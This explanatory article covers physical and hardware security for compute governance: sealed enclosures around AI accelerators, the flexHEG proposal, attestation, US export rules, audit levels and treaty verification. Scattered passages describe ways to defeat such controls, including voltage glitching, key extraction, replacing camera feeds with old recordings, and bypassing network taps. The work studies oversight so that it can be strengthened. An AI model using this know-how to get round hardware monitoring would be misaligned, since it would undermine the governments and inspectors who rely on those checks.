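# Physical security of whole data centres for AI compute governance

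## AI chips, sealed enclosures and the governance of computing power

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. A government might, for example, cap the amount of computation used for a single model or require a licence for very large clusters of chips. Such rules are vulnerable to tampering because the owner of the hardware can open it. A technician with enough time might replace the software that counts computations, or read out the secret key that a chip uses to sign reports about its own use. Some proposals would therefore put AI chips in a secure enclosure, which reveals or reacts to attempts to reach the hardware inside. The enclosure could be a casing around one chip, a server or a rack, or it could be a whole data centre, where walls, guards and monitored cables serve as the enclosure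 for thousands of chips.

Most of these designs have not been built. For decades, manufacturers have sold sealed modules that store cryptographic keys, and data centres typically have cameras already, but a sealed AI cluster that rival states would trust still exists only as proposals and partial prototypes.

### Accelerators and their arrangement

An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and using AI. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2024) observes that AI itself is hard to govern because it is intangible and has so many uses. Accelerators are easier to govern because they are physical objects, developers need huge quantities of them for the most advanced models, and few firms make them.

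Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. That version has 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights, that make up a model). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 accelerators of a type with slower links between chips. Petrie and Aarne also report that Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, while AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei offer competing designs.

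Inside a data centre, the chips sit in nested units. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, a tray (a flat server that slides into a rack) holds two circuit boards, each with two accelerators, an ordinary processor and network cards. Eighteen trays make up a system of 72 accelerators, which fills one or two racks. Dedicated switches link every accelerator to every other at high speed, and optical cables connect the system to other racks. A pod is a group of racks that share a fast network and run as one unit, and a large building can hold many pods. A separate network connects to storage and the internet, and another carries management signals such as temperature and power readings.

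Each of these levels is a candidate for the protected boundary, the surface that an attacker must cross to reach the hardware.

### The flexHEG proposal

One detailed design for sealed accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple conceived it, and he, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann developed it in an interim report in August 2024 and a three-part report in April 2025, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. They start from the problem that states may accept limits on AI only if their rivals do the same, but no state wants foreign inspectors reading its models, and there is no third party they all trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware in place of a trusted third party.

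One of the hardware's two components is the guarantee processor, a small auxiliary chip, ideally with an openly published design, that sits between the accelerator and outside systems. It has access to the data and instructions that pass in and out and to part of the accelerator's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. Its owner can use it only for verification, for instance to sign a certificate that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without giving the exact figure. It can also enforce rules by blocking computations that break them. For example, it could stop the accelerator unless the owner installs a software update about every three months, and accept only updates that several designated parties have signed, so that no single government could rewrite the rules.

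Without the other component, the secure enclosure, an owner could wire around the guarantee processor or tap the signals inside. In the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple concede that cryptography alone could in theory verify some claims about AI with no new hardware. But such methods remain extremely expensive at AI's scale, and Ammann and Dalrymple argue that a scheme with no anchor in the hardware is open to many cheap forms of tampering.

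Timing is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. But they roughly estimated that a version integrated into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development, counting from when a manufacturer began serious work. They therefore give much of their attention to parts that engineers could add to existing machines, such as a modified network card.

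### How an enclosure detects and responds to tampering

A thin conductor runs through the wall of the casing in a winding pattern or a mesh to detect tampering. A circuit continuously measures its capacitance or resistance, which changes if a drill cuts or disturbs the conductor. A more experimental method measures how radio waves propagate inside the casing, since a foreign object alters this, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite has been tested only with metal probes.

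Some attacks leave the wall intact, so the designs add sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature and its rate of change, and voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances of the power supply that can make a chip skip a security check. Each sensor can trigger the response on its own, so an attacker cannot prevent the response by disabling just one. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

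The casing can also supply the secret key. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that measures tiny irregularities in a piece of hardware and computes a key from them. If it measures the mesh in the casing's wall, breaking the wall changes the measurements, and the circuit can no longer compute the right key. The device then cannot sign valid statements or decrypt its own data. A PUF needs no battery, but it may take seconds to compute the key, whereas active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. The key must also pass through wires and memory cells whenever the device uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there.

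The right response to an alarm depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects confidential data, the device should erase its keys and everything stored with them. It should also send a regular "all OK" signal while it is intact, so that its supervisors can investigate any device whose signal stops. If the aim is to keep an accelerator from ever running outside the rules, erasure may not be enough, and the device has to disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne list three ways of doing so. Large capacitors could discharge a destructive voltage into the chip, which is the simplest method to retrofit. Manufacturers could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, one-time switches that make the chip useless if set wrongly. The third and most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns out the critical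 parts. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, reported experiments with at least one related method of physically destroying a GPU.

A self-destruct circuit is an obvious target for sabotage, so Petrie and colleagues keep the detection and response circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor to prevent anyone from triggering them remotely.

A casing without openings would trap the heat from an Nvidia B200 accelerator, which gives off up to 1,200 watts. For air cooling, the designers suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the casing could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

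### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive designs

A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of interference that an inspection can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference and responds immediately by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Tamper evidence is enough to support claims about the past, such as "these accelerators trained no model above the limit", as long as inspectors can visit and violations don't have to be stopped the moment they start. Enforcing promises about the future requires tamper response, because otherwise an owner could change their mind, break the seal and keep using the chips.

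Tamper evidence is much the easier of the two to build, since it probably requires neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne propose borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials, and estimate that adapting existing methods to data centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years. They acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. This argument is reasonable for rules about large training runs, which take thousands of chips to violate, but weak for the theft of model weights, where opening a single device may be enough.

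### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of adversary

In the literature on verification, the prover is the party that runs the data centre and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. In the scheme of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for instance, the verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The prover must later show, on request, that its declared computations account for that traffic. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States, China and other jurisdictions, in which each government would presumably be a prover at home and a verifier abroad.

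A covert adversary cheats only where it expects not to be caught. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. Such a company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it can involve only a few trusted people and tamper with only a few devices. A state acting covertly could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It might also have helped design the enclosure and left in a weakness to a particular laser attack that only its own engineers know about.

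An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. One example would be a government that abandons a treaty, seizes the data centres on its territory and has thousands of experts remove the guarantee hardware. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary, who fears discovery, but not an overt one.

### Attestation

The key inside an enclosure matters chiefly because it is used for attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. In the version that Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes, the factory fuses a private signing key into each GPU, where no software can read it. At start-up the GPU signs a report on its own state. A checking service compares this report with known-good values, along with measurements from the main processor's trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents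 the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. The owner of a model sends the key that decrypts it only if everything matches. A single-use challenge at the start of the exchange keeps an operator from replaying an old report, as in the standard that the company OPAQUE published in September 2026. The signing key is the weak point, because a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in its chip or an attacker has extracted it, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes. The signature also does not show where the chip is. Nvidia's system has grown quickly. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described an early version limited to a single server. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, but encrypted links do not stop someone from opening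 the chip that holds the key.

### The state of the art

Sealed hardware is usually judged against FIPS 140, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which store and use secret keys for banks and other institutions. Its highest rating is level 4. IBM's 4758 module reached that level under the first version of the standard and went on sale in 1998, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had extracted a key from the older 4758. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so the lack of a known break is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open design. These modules also don't have to fit the dimensions of an AI server or shed its heat, and Petrie and colleagues note that no standard exists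 for tamper protection suited to AI chips.

Petrie and Aarne judge that states, the adversaries that matter most for a treaty, can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. They could not estimate the cost of defeating the enclosure on each additional device. That cost matters because a state that wants to escape a licensing rule may have to modify thousands or even millions of accelerators. An enclosure that takes weeks of expert labour to open would still slow it down a great deal.

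Work on prototypes has been piecemeal. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) already called for a mesh in the style of FIPS 140 that would disable the chip. The interim report a month later described a proof of concept that was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and was not intended to meet the full security requirements. Longview Philanthropy, in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered $2 million to $10 million for work that includes secure enclosures. AMD has announced chips with a sensor layer bonded to the back of the silicon, where an attacker can use infrared light to observe or disturb the circuits. The chip will not start if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples will not arrive before the second half of 2027, and that AMD warns against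 reading "tamper-resistant" as "tamper-proof". The chips are for defence systems, networking and industrial equipment, and AMD does not offer them as accelerators for AI servers.

There have been fewer attempts to break such hardware than to design it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one side builds verification equipment for servers and the other attacks it. The paper cites an assessment that ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field.

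Petrie and colleagues expect physical security for early flexHEGs to be minimal or to depend on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras, perhaps with a makeshift response that wipes the memory when a sensor detects an intruder. Locks and cameras are better suited to protecting a room than a chip. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre and combining it with physical security that outsiders can check, including cameras that third parties can access. The earlier technical report already allowed for enclosures that hold one chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or something larger. Larger enclosures may be less secure, but they are probably faster to design and deploy because they need not fit a particular accelerator so closely. Petrie and Aarne write that "as an extreme example,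 the 'secure enclosure' could be an entire datacenter".

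## Governance schemes that would rely on a guarded data centre

Whether a whole building can serve as the secure enclosure depends on who has to trust it and what they need to trust it to do. Good locks and loyal guards help a developer that fears spies, but a rival government that suspects the developer of training a forbidden model learns little from the locks, and the guards' loyalty to the developer makes its problem worse. Governments and researchers have proposed four kinds of scheme that would rely on a guarded data centre: protecting model weights from theft, attaching security conditions to exported chips, auditing AI developers within one country, and verifying an international agreement on AI development.

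| Scheme | What it protects | Who is distrusted | What the building helps to show | Who guards and who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | The weights and the developer's trade secrets | Outside thieves, including foreign states, and disloyal staff | Nobody has reached the machines or carried the weights out | The operator guards and checks itself, perhaps with help from its own government |
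| Conditions on exported chips | The exporting state's control over who uses its chips | Smugglers, barred customers and, to a degree, the operator | The chips are still at the approved site, and barred people cannot reach them | The operator guards; officials of the exporting state inspect |
| Domestic audits | The public's ability to rely on a developer's claims | The developer | Security measures exist in practice, and the site holds no hidden chips | The developer guards; independent auditors or a regulator inspect |
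| International agreement | Each state's confidence that its rivals keep to the limits | The operator and the government behind it | Declared chips have stayed, undeclared chips have not arrived, and the monitors are untouched | The host state guards; foreign or international inspectors run their own monitoring |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats security and verification as separate capacities. Security means measures that protect the parts of an AI system from unauthorised access, use or tampering. Verification is the ability to check claims about a system's development, behaviour and safety. A fence can serve either purpose. Around a store of model weights, it protects the operator from outsiders, but under a treaty it has to restrain the operator on everyone else's behalf, even though the operator owns the fence and pays the guards.

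An operator worried about theft wants only its own security staff to see the picture from a camera over a server hall door. The same camera is of little use to a treaty inspector if the operator can replace the live picture with an old recording, so the inspector needs control of the camera, its cable and the recorder. Inspections can also conflict with protecting the model weights, because they bring more outsiders near the machines.

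Export conditions and domestic audits fall in between. The outside party suspects the operator of carelessness or commercial cheating, but can usually pressure the operator by withholding chips or going to court.

### Protecting model weights

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, to develop gradually from requirements to notify the government. Companies would first tell their government how they protect a training run and its weights, physically and digitally. Later the government would set the protections itself and make them stricter. Belfield measures security on a scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. By his account, no company in September 2024 met even SL3, the level at which a developer can probably stop cybercrime groups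 and disloyal employees. He thinks developers may need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5, where the attacker may be a state.

The operator wants to prevent theft of its model weights because it has a great deal to lose, so its government can leave the guarding to it and check mainly for negligence. The security standard is still demanding, because a stolen copy works as well as the original and no later inspection can recover it. Guarding the building also blocks only some routes for theft, since the weights can leave over a network cable.

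Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a use for weight security besides preventing theft. Some rules apply to every running copy of a model, such as a rule that a deployed system must keep to the conditions of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know where all the copies are. If strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre, every copy runs there, and inspectors can cover them all by closely monitoring that building. This only works if the controls on outgoing data apply to the operator as well as to thieves.

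The security of model weights also affects how much diplomacy is necessary. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and very strong protection of weights preserved the American lead, the US government could govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without fearing that the same systems would appear elsewhere.

### Security conditions on exported chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that administers export controls, issued *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). This rule created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let exporters ship chips to foreign data centres that had earned approval in advance, without a separate licence for each shipment.

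When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the programme, it said it would list each approved data centre by name and location in the export regulations. An operator could use the chips only at its own approved data centre. It could move them within the country only to another of its approved locations, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. Sites in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were not eligible.

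An applicant had to describe the physical security of every location that would house controlled chips. BIS gave round-the-clock and third-party monitoring as examples. The applicant also had to supply its rules for employee access, a personnel security plan, a plan for logging and for handling incidents, an account of how much computing power the various uses required, and a list of current and potential customers. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then considered whether the applicant could prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, and whether it agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. The host government had to give the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.

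BIS would send each successful applicant a letter with conditions fitted to the risk. Its examples included physical security measures, inspections by US officials as necessary, a ban on access by people working for entities or countries of concern, and a limit on the computing power that such customers could get. The operator had to report twice a year on its inventory, the arrival date and recipient of each delivery, its customers, and how they used the machines. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time. In its paperwork estimate for the rule, BIS expected ten applications.

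These terms include much of what a guarded data centre would need, such as a listed address, an inventory and visits by outside officials. But applicants described their own physical security, and officials judged it case by case. Between visits, officials relied on the operator's own reports. That is reasonable for a company that would lose business if caught cheating, but only an on-site count would expose an operator willing to falsify its inventory.

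The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 imposed licensing requirements worldwide. Its baseline security obligations for validated end users were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, made the repeal formal. The law firms Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), report that the rule also ended the Data Center Validated End User programme.

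BIS's rules now depend mainly on who uses the computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This measure rates a chip's computing speed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* puts Nvidia's H200 below 21,000, the ceiling under which BIS considers exports to China case by case. The threshold therefore corresponds to at least about 570 H200s, far fewer than a large data centre holds. Linked data centres that share work are counted together.

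According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. The control can also apply to chips already installed. An operator that later begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold needs permission from BIS, even if the original shipment was lawful.

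The 2024 programme guarded against chips leaving an approved building and against the wrong people gaining access to them there, while the new test is aimed at customers who use the chips remotely. A fence does not stop someone from logging in over the internet, and counting chips does not show who rents them. Contracts and ownership records are better evidence of who the renters are.

Some export licence requirements still depend on location. BIS has added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which Katten says must report monthly. Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that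 BIS reviews applications under the new data-centre control case by case. Officials could therefore write physical security or site visits into an individual licence, but an operator can no longer apply for the standing approval that BIS offered in 2024.

### Audits of AI developers

Regulators already consider how much computing power developers use when deciding which ones deserve closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on large training runs and large clusters until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that companies report these figures themselves, and that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical means of checking them.

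Belfield proposes checks at the data centre. Auditors of the largest sites would first receive detailed, anonymised reports of use. In one method he cites, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Regulators might later visit, compare the site with the reports and look for tampering with any monitoring features in the chips. The visit could also reveal that someone had smuggled chips out, which would support export controls. A company that refused oversight might lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

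How much anyone can conclude from an audit depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1:** Auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing a system, mostly through an outside interface, and rely heavily on the company's statements.
- **AAL-2:** Over several months, auditors reproduce some of the company's own tests, interview staff and read records of how it allocated computing power. They can still miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.
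- **AAL-3:** Auditors have full access to the models and follow major decisions as they happen, over several years. Their accounts of computing power should reveal any large undisclosed run. They assume that their monitoring equipment works, and they could not detect chips that someone had compromised in the supply chain.
- **AAL-4:** Several independently selected teams inspect facilities at short notice, use attestation from the hardware, keep tamper-evident logs and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power that is missing from the accounts.

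AAL-4 is meant to support conclusions even about a company that has ample resources and takes every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues modelled it on arms control verification, and they think cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety may eventually need it. In January 2026 they judged both AAL-3 and AAL-4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain. For now, they recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

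They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of a large data centre, so the missing tools seem to be a bigger obstacle than the price.

For a guarded building, AAL-2 and AAL-4 differ greatly. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the theft of models, among other risks, and an AAL-2 auditor can help prevent it by checking whether staff follow the written access rules. But the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and so cannot treat the company's own door records as proof that it has no hidden cluster.

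Auditors are also a security risk, because they see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises under controlled conditions, or on monitored devices. The tests also need protection from the company, which might prepare its models for them if it could watch. OpenMined's PySyft software has supported evaluations that protect both sides, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the secure areas of Nvidia H100 accelerators, but so far only on small systems outside production.

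### Verifying an international agreement

The party suspected of breaking an international agreement may be a government, but Scher and Thiergart begin with a measure that needs no new chips. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the accelerators and set up security cameras, so that declared chips could not leave unnoticed. They argue that states could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. The alternative is a chip that reports its own location, which would spare states the visits but would work only if nobody extracted the chip's secret key.

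*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the prover says, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, it has to confirm that the prover has accounted for everything its known data centres did, and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation. The paper covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months.

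Guarding a building mostly helps to verify claims about known data centres. It can support claims that nobody has removed a declared chip, brought in an undeclared one, or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Inspectors can investigate these claims without reading any code, because the claims are about whether people or objects crossed a boundary or someone handled a device.

Physical security measures do not show what the chips computed. Ten thousand accelerators could stay in their racks, under constant watch, and be used to train a model far above the agreed limit. The verifier needs data about workloads to check claims about the size of a training run or the tests a model has passed.

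What Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting combines physical and computational evidence. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks it, and the data centre must also show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose that a site declares 10,000 accelerators, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm jobs that used 7 million, 200,000 are unexplained, and the remaining question is whether a forbidden run would fit into them. But if the hall also holds 1,000 undeclared accelerators, another 720,000 chip-hours exist outside the register, and the calculation can't rule out a violation. The verifier therefore needs physical evidence from the building that the declared total is complete.

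Checking the register is harder than counting chips. A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but the prover will not want to put its models on a rival's computers. Scher and Thiergart therefore call for a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe is secure enough not to leak the material, though they admit this would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues also include small clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of infrastructure yet to be built. A treaty might need a second guarded building, probably a much smaller one, to protect the prover's secrets from the verifier.

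Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal in which inspectors would use the wiring as evidence of what the chips are doing. A group of 128 chips would have fast links to one another and only a very slow connection to anything outside. The slow connection can carry the text that a finished model produces for its users, but it cannot efficiently carry the updates that many groups of chips would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and their capacity without access to the code, and guarding the room would prevent anyone from adding a faster link. The method probably needs only minor changes to existing technology. Its main weakness is that better methods of distributed training could work over slower links, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

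Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying an agreement, so that it would not depend on any single method: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced a good deal. The taps and sensors would need physical security, because a prover left alone with them could bypass a tap or feed a sensor false readings, but Baker and colleagues do not list it as a separate layer.

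They also warn that verification can do harm by exposing sensitive information or concentrating power. Equipment that can enforce a rule as well as check it is especially risky, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This is a reason to give foreign inspectors cameras and meters before considering whether to give them the power to shut a data centre down.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to employ the inspectors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. His plan for the agency has five phases: model evaluations, a network of national institutes, agreed safeguards, the first monitoring of compliance, and finally trial audits and inspections of data centres. He would pair the agency with an agreement that only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips, which would give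 governments a reason to accept inspection.

In April 2026, Ansari still placed international proposals of this sort at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The methods a treaty most needs, such as counting operations on the chip and proving cryptographically how a model was trained, were also the least mature. Ansari argues that such hardware should reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to open. Guarded buildings meet that standard fairly well, at least against a covert adversary, because an inspector can find a missing chip or a dead camera.

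## What changes when the protected boundary grows from a chip to a building

A boundary around one chip has to let through power, heat and data, and one around a building also has to let through repair staff, spare parts and deliveries. The boundary's size affects how often someone has to open it and how much an attacker gains by getting through once. Designers can put one boundary inside another.

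### What crosses the boundary at each size

A chip's protected boundary is the package around the silicon. No person or spare part crosses it, because operators replace broken chips instead of repairing them. Petrie and Aarne think tampering with the chip's circuits would probably require advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire them.

If the protected boundary is the chip package, everything outside it is exposed, so the chip should encrypt whatever it sends out. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power this would take on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. They assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. The H100's fast links to other accelerators carry 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting that traffic would take 900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 / (1.98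 × 10<sup>15</sup>), or about 3% of its computing power. The figure would be about 11% if the accelerator's main memory were outside the boundary, and about 0.5% if only the slower connection towards the wider network crossed it. Encryption takes less computing power with a wider boundary because the busiest wires are inside it.

An attacker who breaks into one chip can use that chip and whatever its keys unlock, which may be more than the chip's own data. In the encrypted cluster that Petrie and Aarne outline, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key and shares that key with all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one recipient could therefore read or forge the transmissions of every device that sends data to it.

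A casing around a circuit board or tray needs connectors for power, coolant and cables. The advantage is that staff can handle the board or tray as a sealed box. A technician can swap a faulty tray for a new one without opening either, and the faulty one can go to a workshop that the verifier watches. A breach of one casing exposes a handful of accelerators.

A rack-sized enclosure also contains switches, power supplies and many cables. Someone has to open it to replace any of these or to reach a tray, and one breach may expose 72 accelerators. A pod-sized enclosure is a room or a fenced part of one. People work inside the boundary, and anyone allowed to enter can touch any rack unless the racks have their own locks.

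A building has to admit electricity, cooling water, network cables, staff, contractors and deliveries. Even a building may be too small for the largest clusters. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. Meta links nearby buildings into a single fast network. The cables between the guarded buildings carry training traffic, so either the traffic must be encrypted or the cables must be guarded too.

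The size of the boundary matters most against an overt adversary. If opening one chip's casing takes an expert a week, opening the casings of 100,000 accelerators would take more than 1,900 years of expert labour, although the experts would surely get faster with practice. If the boundary is the building, a government that seizes it only has to get past the outer wall once to reach all 100,000. Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure also has more surface where a flaw can occur. But they think it could be useful around smaller enclosures, since it could make it harder for an attacker to bring heavy laboratory tools near the chips.

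### Cooling through a sealed wall

All the heat that the accelerators give off has to cross the boundary. Each Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them give off up to about 86 kilowatts and 100,000 give off up to 120 megawatts, not counting the other equipment.

Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for a boundary close to the chip. The protective layer could lie between the face of the chip and its cooling plate, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which leaves little room for sensors. Alternatively, the enclosure could also contain the cooling plate, in which case the heat has to get out through the enclosure wall.

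Air cooling needs large openings, so the proposal is to fill them with metallised foam. Liquid cooling needs only pipes, which could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier that lets liquid through. Alternatively, a closed loop inside the casing leaves no open channel for a probe because the liquids inside and outside never mix, but a leak or a failed pump inside the loop becomes another reason to open the enclosure.

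Systems as dense as the NVL72 already require liquid cooling at the chip, so the foam matters mainly for older or less tightly packed servers. Petrie and Aarne present all these arrangements as theoretical options.

Cooling is much easier to reconcile with security around a building than around a chip. The cooling pipes and air ducts pass through the outer wall far from any chip, and engineers can fit them with grilles and cameras without worrying about a few millimetres of extra thickness. But pipes and cables can still carry signals out of the building.

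### How often someone has to open the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after its maker has closed it. But the more accelerators it holds, the more likely one is to fail. If each accelerator has a probability r of failing within a year, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the n accelerators in an enclosure fails that year is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>.

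Meta's training of Llama 3 provides one value for r. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them, or about 246, to GPU issues, including GPU memory faults. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs, so the yearly rate was roughly (246 / 16,384) × (365 / 54), or 10% per accelerator.

A more recent figure from Meta is lower. Salpekar and colleagues report an average of 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.1 interruptions per GPU per year. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions they list, so r comes to about 3%. They attribute the drop in computing-circuit faults to earlier repairs and the aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs, while memory has become the most common cause.

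The lower rate may not hold for bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, whereas scaling up from their smaller job in proportion to GPU count would give only about 29 a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) identifies ten GPU failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs. That is 13% a year, though ten failures are too few for a reliable rate.

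Some faults can be fixed without opening the unit. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require someone to reset, repair or replace it. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting resolved 73%. Operators can also do many resets remotely. In Lablup's list of error codes, the prescribed fix is to restart the program after a contained memory error and to reset the GPU after an error on the links between GPUs. Even when a GPU drops off its connection to the server, the first step is to reboot the machine.

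The table therefore includes a rate of 1%. This would apply if someone had to open the unit for a third of the faults at Meta's newer rate, or a tenth at the older one.

| Accelerators in the unit | Example | Chance of opening in a year, r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single chip | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 8 | Common type of server | 8% | 22% | 57% |
| 72 | NVL72 system | 52% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
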